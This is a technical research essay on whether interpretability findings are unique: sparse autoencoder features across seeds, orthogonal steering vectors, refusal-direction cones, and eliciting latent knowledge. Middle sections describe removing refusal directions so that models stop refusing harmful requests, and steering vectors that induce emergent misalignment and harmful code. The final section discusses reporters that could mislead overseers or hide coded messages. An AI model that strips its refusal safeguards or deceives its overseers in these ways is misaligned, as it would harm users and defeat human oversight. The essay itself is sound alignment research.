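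The approximation that Bou and colleagues use makes this harder to notice because it treats the weights as independent. In this example, it would give each weight a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.5. For an answer that is polite but short, with φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = −1, the reward is θ₁ − θ₂. The true standard deviation of that reward is 1.4, but the approximation gives 0.14. An auditor could avoid this error by computing the full distribution and reporting its widest direction as well as its volume. Even then, the spread would cover only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen φ's.

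### Matching features between dictionaries

Comparing two sparse autoencoders takes more work, because their features come in no fixed order. Each feature has an encoder vector, which helps determine when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is its entry in the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

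Two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each were trained on Pythia-160M activations from the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order. They differed only in their initial parameter values, yet they shared only 42% of their features. With 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the shared fraction was 30%.

The features without a match were often meaningful. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The closest available feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. So a convincing description is not good evidence that a feature will reappear. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight. A safety team that searched only one autoencoder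 for a worrying concept could therefore miss a feature that another run would have learned.

They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the training problem's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Non-identifiability is a different problem because it concerns the best possible solutions. The distinction matters little to someone who has only one dictionary and can't tell how it compares with the best.

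Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. For two dictionaries with n entries each, they measure consistency as

(1/n) max Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′ₘ₍ᵢ₎)|,

where m pairs each entry aᵢ in the first dictionary with a different entry in the second, and the maximum is over all such pairings. A score of 1 means that the two dictionaries are the same apart from order, sign and scale. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

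The pairs also seem to match in meaning. A language model rated the similarity of paired features' automatic descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. However, Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type of autoencoder its highest consistency, so the score of 0.80 is better evidence of what careful tuning can achieve than of how consistent dictionaries tuned for other purposes would be.

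Song and colleagues showed with artificial data that two learned dictionaries can differ even when both closely match the true directions. They generated data from 80 true directions and fitted dictionaries with 160 entries. The true directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to their best matches in a learned dictionary, but two learned dictionaries had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because runs could use their spare entries differently. With 80 entries for 800 true directions, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. They think real autoencoders resemble this second case, with far more concepts to represent than entries.

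### Features that rarely recur

With only two or three runs, it's hard to tell a feature that never reappears from one that appears half the time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature from one run as reappearing in another if the other run had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs. Another 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

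The unstable features contributed little to the autoencoder's reconstructions or to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by switching off random sets of features. They switched off four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, but switching off the stable ones still did much more damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

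This is reassuring for someone who wants a broad account of what GPT-2 does with ordinary text, but less so for a safety team. A feature that is active once in a million tokens hardly affects average performance, even if it marks the only time a model plans to deceive someone. Rare features are also harder to reproduce. In Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, paired features had an average similarity of 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common one.

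The unstable directions changed from run to run but covered a similar subspace. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also described other runs' unstable features well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 features almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. These 20 features were partially identifiable because the data determined the plane but not the true directions within it.

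The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this example suggests. Its unstable features have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768 (59% to 65%), compared with two for a plane. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap substantially by chance, since a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures about 60% of the variance of anything. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable features may arise in other ways.

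### How much of the disagreement is estimation error

If runs disagree because of estimation error, more data should reduce the disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose to decide which features were shared. For BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of shared features rose from 2% to 17% and then to 29%. For the older ReLU design, it rose from 28% to 41% and then to 47%.

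These differences barely affected the score on the usual test of an autoencoder. The test replaces a model's activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains, on a scale where deleting the activations scores 0. One BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.979 after 5 million tokens, and its reference scored 0.987. A developer who looked only at this score would conclude that 5 million tokens were nearly enough, although the features were still changing.

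Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on part of the data and training on all of it converge on the same features as the data grow. But the proof assumes that the features are identifiable and that training finds the best solution, so it can't show whether real autoencoders meet those conditions.

Their comparisons with the 500-million-token reference also don't show how much of the disagreement comes from using less data. Suppose two runs on 500 million tokens with different seeds share 30% of their features. The run on 50 million tokens would then be about as close to the reference as any run could be, and the amount of data would explain little of the remaining disagreement. If the two large runs shared 90%, most of the gap would come from using less data. Telling these cases apart requires comparing runs on the same amount of data with different seeds.

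The reported agreement may be too high for this purpose. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of paired features, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 positions, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. The small runs and the reference therefore probably shared a seed, which would make their features easier to match.

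In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) provide the missing kind of comparison for a much smaller model, Pythia-70m. They trained autoencoders with three seeds and compared them at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left the rest unlabelled. Among the labelled features they analysed, the stable share rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion, so for this model, most of the disagreement at 50 million tokens was temporary. Since more tokens also meant more training steps, the experiment can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of unfinished training.

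Training on more tokens doesn't always make features more stable. At 1 billion tokens, 64% of all features were stable when 64 were active at a time, but only 3% were stable when 256 were active. In the dictionaries with 256 active features, the share stayed near zero throughout training. Most features in these dictionaries were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

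Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Paulo and Belrose's results also suggest that more data alone doesn't solve the problem, since their two dictionaries on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features after 8 billion tokens.

A plateau could still come from poor training, if each run gets stuck in a different local optimum. In a further experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary but had far fewer unstable features. Two dictionaries with noticeably different features can therefore fit almost equally well, which suggests genuine ambiguity and not just failed training. With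 longer training, some features of a pooled dictionary drifted towards less reproducible directions, so the training objective doesn't reliably favour the reproducible ones.

A safety team may be able to identify fragile features without training several autoencoders. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics taken from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method rated the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each feature was active. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's direction resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be the most reproducible. On GPT-2, the method was right 77% of the time after they rescaled the statistics.

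### Why the figures differ

These studies report very different levels of agreement, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | Autoencoders compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 features | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 30% of features |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features, 8 billion tokens | Same as above | 42% of features |
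| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features, 500 million tokens | Average decoder similarity of paired features | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, 1 billion tokens | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% of features |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Same as above | Match in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% of features |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 features, 1 billion tokens | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% of features |
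| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 50 million tokens against 500 million | Same as Paulo and Belrose | 29% of features |

The average similarity between paired features is different from the share of features that match. If six pairs out of ten have a similarity of 0.98 and the other four have 0.53, the average is 0.80, but only 60% of the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* avoids confusing the two by reporting several measures, including the average similarity, the share of features above 0.7, and the stricter encoder-and-decoder rule.

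The share of features that match also depends heavily on the threshold. When Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with 50 million and 500 million tokens, 62% of features matched at a threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7. Requiring each feature to have its own partner, rather than letting several share one, makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose tried it both ways, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, and each team got nearly the same matches.

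Requiring a match in more runs also lowers the figure, so the same GPT-2 autoencoders give both 75% and 52%. The 75% is the better comparison for the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for a single pair of runs. Much of the gap between 75% and 42% probably comes from differences between the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow and as more features are active at once, and they worked with a different model and a different part of the network.

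Studies differ on which design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU autoencoders than between TopK autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable, classing 81% of its features as stable compared with 52% for TopK, with about the same number of features active at a time. Their ReLU autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately, though, so it may have been more stable because it left out details that are hard to recover consistently. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than ReLU, but many features in their ReLU dictionaries were almost never active, which lowered the average. Excluding those features would give the same dictionaries a higher score.

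Several of the experiments used the same order of training data for every seed. This isolates the effect of the starting values, but Lim and colleagues point out that it probably makes the runs easier to match. Independent teams would have different data and seeds, so their results might agree less.

Nearly all of these figures compare dictionaries, but someone using an autoencoder to interpret a particular text reads the code it produces for that text. Lim and colleagues found that stable features with matching directions also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. In the tests of the identifiable sparse autoencoder, however, ordinary TopK autoencoders agreed much less on whole codes than on dictionaries.

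## Different steering and refusal directions with the same effect

Researchers who study steering vectors can take a vector that changes a model's behaviour and search for an orthogonal one that changes it in the same way. This is a deliberate search for a different answer, whereas refitting a sparse autoencoder with a new seed may or may not produce one.

### More than 800 vectors for writing code

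In July 2024 a researcher described such a search on an online forum. The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations have 2,048 coordinates. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python code when added to its activations at layer 8. A program then adjusted a second vector until adding it at layer 8 produced nearly the same average activations at layer 16 as the first vector did. After each adjustment, the program removed any component along the first vector to keep the two at right angles. A third vector was kept at right angles to both, and so on.

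More than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, made the model write code, although some of the code was malformed and at least one vector produced what looked like JavaScript. After about 1,000 vectors, the search mostly stopped finding ones that worked. Roughly the first 700 gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the original vector. The researcher measured these probabilities on a single prompt, but reported that the vectors also had an effect on other kinds of prompts. Two other starting vectors, one that made the model answer as an alien species and one that made it write science problems, each seemed to have about 800 counterparts too.

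So more than one direction can make this model write code. But the 800 vectors may be less different than they look, because vectors at right angles to each other can still each have a component in the same direction. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 0). If a model responded only to the first coordinate, both vectors would have the same effect. Readers of the post suggested that the coding vectors might likewise each have a component along one "true" coding direction.

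### Could they all share one direction?

Suppose the true direction is u, with length 1, and c₁, c₂, … are its cosines with a set of vectors at right angles to one another. Then

c₁² + c₂² + … ≤ 1,

because the cosines are coordinates of u, and by Pythagoras their squares can't add up to more than its squared length. The average cosine of 800 vectors with u is therefore at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, which corresponds to an angle of 88°. No more than 11 of them could have a cosine of 0.3, since 12 × 0.3² = 1.08.

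Longer vectors partly get around this limit. If only a vector's component along u has an effect, the effect depends on the vector's length times its cosine with u. The new vectors had lengths of about 20, so a cosine of 0.035 would give each of them a component of 0.7 along u. The original vector, with length 7, would have the same component if its cosine with u were 0.1. All 801 vectors could then produce their effect through u alone, which would explain why the new ones had to be longer.

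But the original vector would then be 84° away from u, the direction that produced its effect. This would be surprising, because the method that found the vector searches for vectors of a fixed length that change later activations as much as possible. A vector of the same length, 7, pointing along u would have a component in that direction ten times as large as the original vector's.

The researcher's experiments with averages are stronger evidence against this explanation. If only the component along u mattered, the average of 20 coding vectors should work about as well as a typical one, because averaging vectors also averages their components. But the average of the first 20 produced no code, and the average of the first two produced it only sometimes. A reader pointed out that averaging n vectors at right angles to each other divides their length by √n. The averages produced code again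 when the researcher multiplied them by √n to restore the length.

A curved response would behave this way. Suppose a toy model writes code whenever v₁² + v₂² is at least 1, where v₁ and v₂ are the first two coordinates of the added vector. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) work. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), fails because its sum of squares is only 0.5, but multiplying it by √2 gives (0.71, 0.71), which works. Any sufficiently long vector in this plane works, so the toy model has no single true coding direction. The real network is more complicated, but the averages fit this picture better than they fit a single direction with a proportional effect.

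The layers between 8 and 16 must therefore turn many different inputs into nearly the same output. A search that can adjust 2,048 numbers freely will find such inputs, whether or not the model ever produces them. Some of the new vectors had no effect on coding when the researcher shortened them to the original's length of 7. They match the original's effect only at nearly three times its length, which may push activations outside their normal range. The researcher suggested checking whether these vectors are strongly present in the activations when the model writes code without steering. If they aren't, they can cause coding without being part of how the model normally writes code.

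### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors generally can't be unique. They approximate the effect of adding a vector v to the activations by

change in output ≈ α J(x) v,

where α is the steering strength and J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each coordinate of the activation for prompt x changes slightly. The outputs here are logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. If J(x)v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The vectors that J(x) turns into zero form its null space. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v has no effect either, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

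The argument is correct if a suitable v₀ exists. One is easy to find when there are fewer outputs than coordinates. If an activation has three coordinates and the outputs depend only on the first two, changing the third doesn't affect the outputs. But language models have far more outputs than coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical figures of about 50,000 outputs and 4,000 coordinates. If a model has two coordinates and three outputs, equal to the first coordinate, the second, and their sum, any change to the activation changes at least one output.

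Venkatesh and Kurapath expect a large null space anyway, because outputs vary mainly in a limited number of ways. They measure this with the effective rank, which ignores directions whose effect is below a small fraction of the largest effect, such as one ten-thousandth. Adding such a direction to a vector still changes the output very slightly, so the original and modified vectors are hard to distinguish but not strictly non-identifiable.

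The same v₀ also has to work for every prompt. In one example, the paper assumes that 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions affect the output and that the remaining 896 are the same for all prompts. Two unrelated null spaces of this size would normally share only the zero vector, because 896 + 896 is less than 4,096. Real prompts pass through the same network, so their null spaces could overlap more, but the amount of overlap would have to be measured.

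Some models do have an exact null space common to all prompts. In GPT-2, each later layer subtracts the average of the coordinates before using an activation, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect on the output. These shifts span one dimension out of 768. Llama and Qwen models, which Venkatesh and Kurapath studied, don't subtract the average, so they lack this symmetry.

Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument, which resembles the proofs about linear maps between models. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the model behaves as before, but the steering vector v becomes Av. This compares two different networks, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't provide a second vector for a network whose weights are fixed.

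Neither argument explains the coding vectors. If the later layers were linear, the average of 800 vectors with the same effect would also have that effect, but it did not.

### Tests with random vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, such as formality, they made 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and subtracted the average activations on one side from those on the other to get a vector v. They then chose a random vector v⊥ at right angles to v. On 100 new prompts, they compared text produced by adding v with text produced by adding v + v⊥.

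The researchers scored text for formality, politeness and humour, mainly by counting words typical of each trait. The average difference between the two sets of scores was 0.080 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama. Both figures are below 0.2, a conventional threshold for a small effect, and the researchers treat the vectors as equivalent.

However, the results don't support the null-space explanation. A random vector is very unlikely to lie entirely in the null space. By the paper's estimate, only 20–25% of its squared length would fall there, so the rest can affect the output. Adding v⊥ should therefore change the output, even if the trait score stays the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that the change may not be small, but argue that it points in no consistent direction and mostly cancels out. This is plausible, but the vectors would then be equivalent only in their effect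 on the trait score.

It is also unclear whether v changed the traits at all. The researchers also tested v⊥ on its own, and it scored 96% to 102% as high as v. If v⊥ were in the null space, adding it alone would leave the score the same as the unsteered model's, and since v scored about the same as v⊥, v would have had no measurable effect either. If v⊥ isn't in the null space, v could have worked only if a random vector raised formality, politeness and humour as much as vectors built to do so. The simplest explanation is that neither vector changed the scores much. For formality, the reported differences also imply scores of around 0.9 out of 1, which leaves little room for an increase.

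The paper predicted that scores for the two sets of text would be highly correlated across prompts. With ten random vectors per trait, the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41. Some of the shortfall could be noise, because a model writes different text each time. Comparing two sets of text produced with the same v would show how much correlation to expect, and comparing both with unsteered text would show whether v works.

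### Cones of refusal directions

Refusal is a better test case, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown that their direction had a large effect in 13 models. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that control refusal. They searched for whole cones of them. A cone here contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

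where the b's are at right angles to one another and none of the weights λ is negative. In two dimensions, this is a quarter of the plane.

They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured how each affected refusal. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions increased, and larger Qwen models seemed to support larger cones. This ambiguity is much milder than with the coding vectors, because the central direction of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine of at least 1/√5, or about 0.45, with every other direction in the cone.

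A single rule can also produce a cone. In the toy model used earlier, harmful requests have the activation (1, 1), and the model refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Removing any direction between the two axes reduces the sum to 1 or less, and adding enough of any such direction to a harmless request's activation causes a refusal. The toy model therefore has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, although its decision depends only on the sum. The cones in real models show that more than one direction can control refusal, but they don't show that refusal has more than one cause inside the model.

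Wollschläger and colleagues address this second question with a stricter test. They first showed that refusal directions at right angles can still depend on each other, since removing one made later activations express the other less strongly. They then searched for pairs in which removing either direction left the expression of the other almost unchanged. They found several such directions, though those found later had weaker effects. Intervening on several at once had a larger effect than intervening on one, which they interpret as evidence of separate mechanisms.

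This is good evidence that the directions don't all describe the same early representation. But the toy model's two coordinates would pass the same test. Changing one doesn't change the other, and their effects add up, yet a single sum determines whether the model refuses. A real model could also combine separate early signals into one later decision. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they fitted all the directions to the same target responses, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

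Measuring more than refusal can distinguish some of these directions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the original Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1. Its score fell to 52.8 when the researchers removed a direction computed from averages, and to 56.7 when they removed one found by their own search. Someone who records only refusals might miss this difference in truthfulness and consider the two directions interchangeable.

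### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons besides safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Recomputing a direction from another sample of the same kind of request gave cosines averaging above 0.95, so estimation error explains little of the difference between kinds.

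A cosine of 0.5 might suggest that these directions share a substantial refusal component, but the method could produce it without one. For most of the 11 kinds, the researchers subtracted average activations on harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refused request, a and b, and the average for harmless prompts, c, are unrelated vectors of length 1, all at right angles. Then

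(a − c)·(b − c) = c·c = 1.

Both differences have length √2, so their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. The two directions resemble each other only because both point away from the same harmless prompts. This may also help explain why adding either one increases refusals. One could test how much of the similarity remains by computing each direction from its own set of harmless prompts, closely matched to the refused ones.

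The paper concludes that adding any of the directions has nearly the same effect on how often a model refuses. This is partly because the reported strengths made the models refuse almost everything. With each of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests that deserved refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. At a lower strength, it refused between 47% and 100% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. The directions may differ only in how much strength they need to produce the same effect. But even at the lowest strength tested, the model refused 89–97% of the requests that deserved it. That rate had so little room to rise that we can't tell from this experiment whether all the directions offer the same trade-off between justified and unjustified refusals.

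The wording of the refusals distinguishes the directions more clearly. The researchers classified 25 refusals for each direction in each model. Gemma cited its own limitations in all 25 refusals produced by the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, and cited safety or ethics in all 25 produced by a general safety direction. The contrast was weaker in Llama, where safety explanations were the most common kind even for the first direction. The effects of removing a direction also varied. Qwen-7B stopped refusing between 0.9% and 73.5% of the harmful requests it had originally refused, depending on which direction the researchers removed.

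The paper attributes the similar effects to a shared core of sparse autoencoder features. For each kind of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that were active most often on refused requests relative to harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. This overlap is consistent with a shared mechanism, but using the same harmless prompts as the comparison for most of the kinds would also increase it.

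### Directions for misaligned behaviour

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that training can favour one direction even when several would work. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found this effect under a wide range of training conditions. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that different misaligned models converge on similar directions for the behaviour.

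If hundreds of directions were equally easy to learn, separate training runs would be unlikely to converge on similar ones. Convergence therefore suggests that some directions are easier to learn than others, but the others could still work. For example, repeating the search that found the first coding vector might never have found the other 800.

A 2026 follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, gives a possible reason for such a preference. A model trained on insecure code could learn to misbehave only in code or to misbehave everywhere, and either behaviour would fit the training examples. The researchers found that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient.

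Even if training favours a direction, one vector may not capture the whole behaviour. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* produced emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by training a single layer. Steering vectors derived from what that layer had learned only partly reproduced the misbehaviour when added to the original model.

Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, tested how much data it takes to find a direction with this effect. The search for each of four vectors used only one example. Each vector made a Qwen model more likely to write a different piece of harmful code, and all four also made its answers to unrelated questions more harmful. Dunefsky applied them together with another vector, which had much less of this effect on its own.

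The cosines between the four vectors ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, with a median of 0.27. Unrelated vectors in this model's 5,120-dimensional activation space would typically have cosines within about 0.014 of zero, so these four have something in common. If each vector is the sum of one shared direction and an unrelated part, a cosine of 0.27 between vectors implies that each has a cosine of √0.27, or about 0.52, with the shared direction.

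The shared direction might represent harmful code more than misalignment in general. A fifth vector, based on a violent answer to an ordinary question, had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.11 with the other four. Steering with one of the code vectors mostly produced general talk of power and suppressing dissent at moderate strengths, but more talk of hacking at high strengths. The vector therefore seems to contain something specific to its training example as well as something more general.

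Averaging these vectors seems to preserve their effect, unlike averaging the coding vectors. Dunefsky told a reader that an average of the harmful-code vectors still appeared to cause misaligned answers, based on a quick look at samples and not a full experiment. Dunefsky's earlier post, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, describes a related result for refusal. Vectors based on different examples had very low cosine similarities with one another, but vectors between two of them scored no worse on the measure used to find the original pair. This fits a connected region of working vectors, such as a cone, better than a collection of isolated ones.

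The cosine limit for the coding vectors has a more general form that allows these cases to be compared. If n vectors have an average cosine of ρ with one another, their average cosine with any single direction is at most

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

When ρ = 0, this reduces to 1/√n. For the 11 kinds of refusal, the table assumes an average cosine of about 0.5.

| Vectors | Cosines between them | Highest possible average cosine with one direction |
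|---|---|---|
| 800 coding vectors | 0 | 0.035 |
| Five edges of a refusal cone (Wollschläger and colleagues) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Four harmful-code vectors (Dunefsky) | 0.22 to 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Directions for 11 kinds of refusal (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*) | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.74 |

Only the coding vectors are too different to have a substantial shared direction. In the other cases, a shared direction could account for much of the effect, but the cosines aren't enough to tell whether it does. To find out, researchers could split each vector into the part along the shared direction and the remainder, then steer with each part separately. If the remainders worked as well as the whole vectors, the shared direction would not explain the effect.

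## Finding out what a model knows when rival answers fit equally well

Researchers can check a steering vector by adding it to a model's activations and watching what the model does. They can't check a report of what a model knows this way, because the most valuable reports are about things that people can't find out for themselves. Two methods of producing these reports may therefore agree on every case that people can check and disagree on all the others.

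### Two reporters that pass the same tests

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through a thought experiment in which an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. But a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera also produces a video that looks good. To predict that video for the right reasons, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, and in this sense it knows about the theft.

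The proposed remedy is a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the correct answers for simple plans they fully understand, and training fits the reporter to those answers. At least two reporters would fit them perfectly. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the plan and the predicted video would believe. On simple plans people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. On a plan that would fool people, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

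More labels of the same kind don't help, because both reporters predict every correct label that people can give. Mistaken labels may even make the wrong reporter, the human simulator, fit better than the direct translator. If people misjudge 1% of cases, 10,000 labels will contain about 100 errors, and only the human simulator will reproduce them.

Labels from people with more information would rule out some human simulators. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. A trusted operator tampers with the camera through one of them and labels the case, while an observer who thinks of only a few others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. One that simulates a person who checks all 100 flaws gets it right, but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics,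 but Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might cost far more than training the predictor. They also consider searching directly for the picture of the world that would let people predict videos best, but it might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, and then people couldn't use it to label videos.

Other proposals leave the labels alone and add a training penalty that should fall more heavily on the human simulator. After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main families. The last two rows of the table come from the contest.

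| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, and a translator needs only a kind of dictionary | If the predictor is large and alien enough, the dictionary is longer than the model of a human |
| Penalise computation | A translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be quick on the cases used in training |
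| Penalise use of the predictor's final results | A human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor | It can check for its own predictor and give nonsense answers with all others |
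| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | A human simulator reports tampering when it is visible but not in a nearly identical case where it is hidden | A more elaborate simulator can pass whatever consistency checks people apply |
| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers | A human simulator changes its answer suddenly once a thief's screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | A small change in activations can be a large change in the world, like adding the word "not" to a sentence |
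| Reward answers that help another AI system | True answers contain information about hidden events | A reporter can hide coded information in its answers to questions that nobody can check |

Another suggestion was to train several reporters with different seeds and keep those that agree. This is another use of repeated fitting, and it has the same weakness as it did with reward models. If training favours human simulators, the simulators will agree with one another and so be kept.

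These counterexamples are weaker than proofs of non-identifiability. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one plausible case where it fails. A rejected proposal might still work on every system anyone builds. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found penalties on computation more promising than most proposals, and Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

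### A loss that any labelling can satisfy

Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, does without human labels, so it has no human errors to copy. For each question, its probe gives the pair of texts that answer "yes" and "no" the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

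Burns and colleagues expected few properties other than truth to satisfy this loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no labelling of the questions achieves zero loss. Let h be 1 for any set of questions and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero.

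For the four questions "Are cats mammals?", "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", "Is Paris in France?" and "Is ice hot?", the correct labelling is 1, 0, 1, 0. The labelling 0, 1, 0, 0 marks the question that contains numbers, and 1, 1, 0, 0 marks the first two for no reason. All 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings have a loss of zero.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It requires a small correction to the loss's second term, so that probabilities near 1 are treated the same way as those near 0. With that correction, subtracting both probabilities from 1 for any chosen set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions without changing the loss. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs have a loss of 0.02.

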